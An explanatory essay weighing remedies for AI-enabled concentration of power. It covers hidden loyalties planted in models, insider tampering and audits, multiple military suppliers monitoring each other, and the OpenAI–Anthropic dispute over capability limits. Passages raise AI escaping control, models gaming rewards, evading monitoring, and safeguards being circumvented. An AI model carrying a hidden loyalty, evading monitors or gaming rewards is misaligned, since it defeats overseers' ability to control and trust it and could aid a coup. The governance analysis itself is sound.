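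Alex Chalmers proposes a more specific way to spread authority over AI in an essay for the Cosmos Institute, which Doug Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes at length. He criticises activists who would move authority from companies and regulators to local communities for not explaining when to trust experts or how to stop a faction from taking over. Chalmers would let professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern the uses of AI that they understand, and leave larger problems, such as the theft of model parameters, to the state. A developer would then have to satisfy doctors, lawyers, teachers and others on their own terms, so winning over a single regulator wouldn't be enough.

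Chalmers concedes that these bodies, however many there are, cannot end the concentration of power among the companies that build the models. The bodies can set terms for what a developer sells, but they cannot control a model it keeps for itself.

### Stopping before superintelligence

Others would avoid the choice between concentrating AI and spreading it by halting the development of superintelligence. In a typical plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them, and research towards superintelligence would be illegal. People could keep using today's AI. If the plan worked, there would be no superintelligence that an executive or president could command, or that could escape human control if it were misaligned.

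A better training method is easier to hide than a large data centre. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports. That number was the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A coalition that capped training at that level would have allowed most of those models. It would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved, and watch ever smaller groups of computers and eventually the researchers themselves. The governments with the power to do this might also exempt their own secret projects.

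A halt would also leave open a coup by a head of state with obedient robots, which doesn't require superintelligence.

### Selling what the company uses itself

Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies exactly level, and notes that a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety. She is more interested in a rule that if a company uses a model internally, it must also sell that model to anyone. A developer that used automated researchers would then have to sell its rivals access to them. The rule would also cover the unreleased models that the US government's review misses.

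A company could evade the rule by charging a price that nobody would pay, or by selling competitors a model that gives worse answers. Even honest sales would give competitors equally good AI workers, but not as many. If a developer runs 10 million copies of a model for its own research and has enough spare computers to sell a rival the use of 100,000, the developer has a hundred times as many copies as the rival.

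Dangerous models are a harder problem for this rule. Anthropic would have had to either put Mythos Preview on general sale or not use it at all. An exception for dangerous models seems necessary, but the models most useful for seizing power are among those most likely to qualify.

Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance. An auditor would need to see which models the company was running on its own computers and compare them with the models customers got. Cotra works at METR, one of the groups Amodei has suggested for such a role.

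### AI that obeys the law above its maker

Cotra's other rule would require developers to train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar. A law-abiding system would refuse to help with a military coup or an illegal cyberattack. Some preparations for a coup, such as giving a model a hidden loyalty, may be legal, so developers would have to forbid those separately.

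An AI system can have difficulty recognising a coup from one conversation. Finding a security flaw, for example, is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to log how people use their systems and look for suspicious patterns over many sessions.

They also suggest ways to stop insiders from tampering with a model. Different teams would control different stages of its development, and several people would review all the code. After training, the company would take a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its parameters that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty added before it was taken. To look for one, auditors would need access to the model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. Even with these checks, any retraining could remove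 the safeguards, and staff constantly retrain models in ordinary research.

This remedy would work much better against a company executive than against a head of government. An executive has to break the law to take over a state, whereas a president with a compliant legislature can change it. The AI also needs a way to determine whether to follow the president or a court when they disagree about what the law requires. For military systems, Davidson and colleagues therefore propose routing orders through several officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them, so that no single person controls enough machines for a coup. A government that fears a war will be tempted to drop this rule because it slows the army down.

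### Several institutions and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues propose deciding separately how widely to share each capability. AI that is good at strategy could go to everyone, or at least to every political party, the auditors and some foreign governments. Employees and auditors would have the best AI for research, so that nobody could give an AI a loyalty too well hidden for anyone else to find. Hacking ability would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Weapons design would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it.

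In their view, the worst arrangement is for exactly one actor to have a dangerous capability. Withholding it from everyone is safe only if the safeguards hold, because the first person to get around them would have it alone. This view answers the dilemma better than a general preference for openness or secrecy. Its main weakness is that a single model may have all of these skills. Sharing the model's strategic advice but not its hacking ability means relying on it to refuse certain requests, and the Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards showed how unreliable that can be.

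Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy AI from several independent developers, whose systems could monitor each other. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its machines. An army with one supplier has a 10% chance of being entirely disloyal. If it buys equally from three, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third of its machines are disloyal rises to 27%. By Davidson's reasoning, a tenth of an automated army could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal machines would resist the disloyal ones, and a government might reasonably hesitate to build an army whose machines are prepared to fight each other.

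They are much more confident that merging the American developers into one national project would be a mistake, unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to audit it with, and the project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best systems.

### Bargaining by the people who supply the data

AI developers also depend on the people who write, research and record the material that models learn from. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that these people are badly paid because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of the profit then goes to whoever can gather and process information on the largest scale. At the extreme, this could lead to what they call a "capital singularity",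 in which very few actors, or even one, hold the money, information and market power.

Their remedy works somewhat like a trade union. Journalists, scientists or patients would give a trusted organisation the right to negotiate for all of them over the use of their data. It could demand payment, reports on how a developer uses the data, or limits on what the resulting AI may do. Researchers would develop methods to estimate how much each group's data improves a model. Competition authorities would have to confirm that this joint bargaining is legal.

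A strike by data suppliers works only if developers can't get the data elsewhere. Developers already have copies of most of what is online, and they could take new material without permission or buy it from people outside the suppliers' organisation. Narayanan believes AI must now learn from practical experience, which would strengthen the hospitals and firms that control access to that experience. But if AI systems can learn by checking their own proofs and programs, data suppliers lose much of their leverage. High fees might also hurt small developers more than large ones. Bargaining could spread some of the wealth from AI, but it would do little to stop a company that already had a model capable of helping it seize power.

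### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went too far beyond their understanding, and they want society to decide where that point lies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they do not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

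OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains the suggested yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token in a text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI's newest models have a loss below 0.8, or a perplexity below about 2.2. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. That makes perplexity an awkward basis for a safety limit, since a model just inside the limit might have unexpected and dangerous abilities.

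Kaplan replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which then teaches it to solve problems, can make it far more capable without changing the loss. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

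| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a system to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Companies' results are also hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens.

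Kaplan would combine tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. This plan is better for preventing a secret lead because it covers what a company does with a model before releasing it.

Neither company has yet made its restraint easy to check. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, and wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. But *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) objects that Anthropic's promise exempts safety research and that the company decides what counts as safety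 research. Outsiders also cannot verify Anthropic's six-week delay to its next large training run, since none of them saw the original schedule.

### Whether an agreement would check the companies or entrench them

A shared limit on capability would affect the leading company differently from a shared delay. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If both must wait 90 days before using each new model for research, the leader stays three months ahead, although slower progress makes that lead less valuable. If both must stop at an agreed level of capability for six months, the rival catches up after three. The leader could still spend the pause buying chips and preparing new methods, then pull ahead again as soon as the limit rose.

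An agreement could therefore weaken the leading company while strengthening the top companies as a group. On September 18, six days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and his main competitors publicly agreed, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that each company may slow down for safety on its own, but that the companies may not agree to do so together (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). American competition law, chiefly the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), existing exemptions for joint research would give the companies only partial protection.

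Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust risk the companies face. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026) reports that David Lawrence, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies chose their words badly and could have agreed on safety procedures instead, with slower releases as a result. An agreement of that kind can still lead to penalties. In a European case, carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines paid about $1 billion in fines because they also agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required.

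Critics from different political camps suspect that the companies want a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) argues that only rich, established companies could afford the rules Amodei wants. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which gives Accenture a strong reason not to offend its client. *The "Safety" Cartel* (2026) adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes.

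These are good reasons not to let the companies write and enforce the rules themselves, but they aren't reasons to reject every limit. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most newcomers, and a public body could choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. Amodei says only legislation can ensure wide compliance. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants government agencies or licensed testers to examine models, and a regulator to have the power to ban the release of dangerous ones.

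An American agreement would also not limit American power over other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) notes that Amodei's September essay called for slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China isn't quite global.

### Remedies against a company and against a government

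Some of these remedies would restrain an ambitious executive by giving more power to officials, and a few would do the reverse.

| Remedy | Against the head of a company | Against a head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Selling models used internally | Strong, if auditors can see inside | Weak, since it leaves state projects alone |
| AI that obeys the law | Strong, if auditors can find hidden loyalties | Weak where the leader can change the law |
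| Several approvals for military orders | Some help | Strong while the rule lasts |
| Several military suppliers | Strong, if loyal machines resist | Makes a supplier that refuses easier to replace |
| Strategic AI for all parties | Some help | Strong |
| A public research commons | Some help, by training auditors | Some help, unless the government controls its funding |
| Bargaining over data | Weak, except over money | Very weak |
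| Limits that companies enforce | Restrain the leader, strengthen the group | Very weak |
| Limits that officials enforce | Strong | Give the government power over every developer |
| A halt to superintelligence | Strong, if inspectors can enforce it | Leaves robot armies and gives the state new powers |

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, competition from OpenAI kept the state from depending on Anthropic, which also made Anthropic's refusal a less effective check on the state.

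Much of this conflict comes from treating the government as one actor. If auditors report only to the White House, only the president learns which company has the most powerful model. Davidson and colleagues propose giving the same information to legislators from all the major parties and to independent experts. If an opposition party knew what the AI could do and had equally good AI to advise it, it could object to a company executive's plans as well as a president's.
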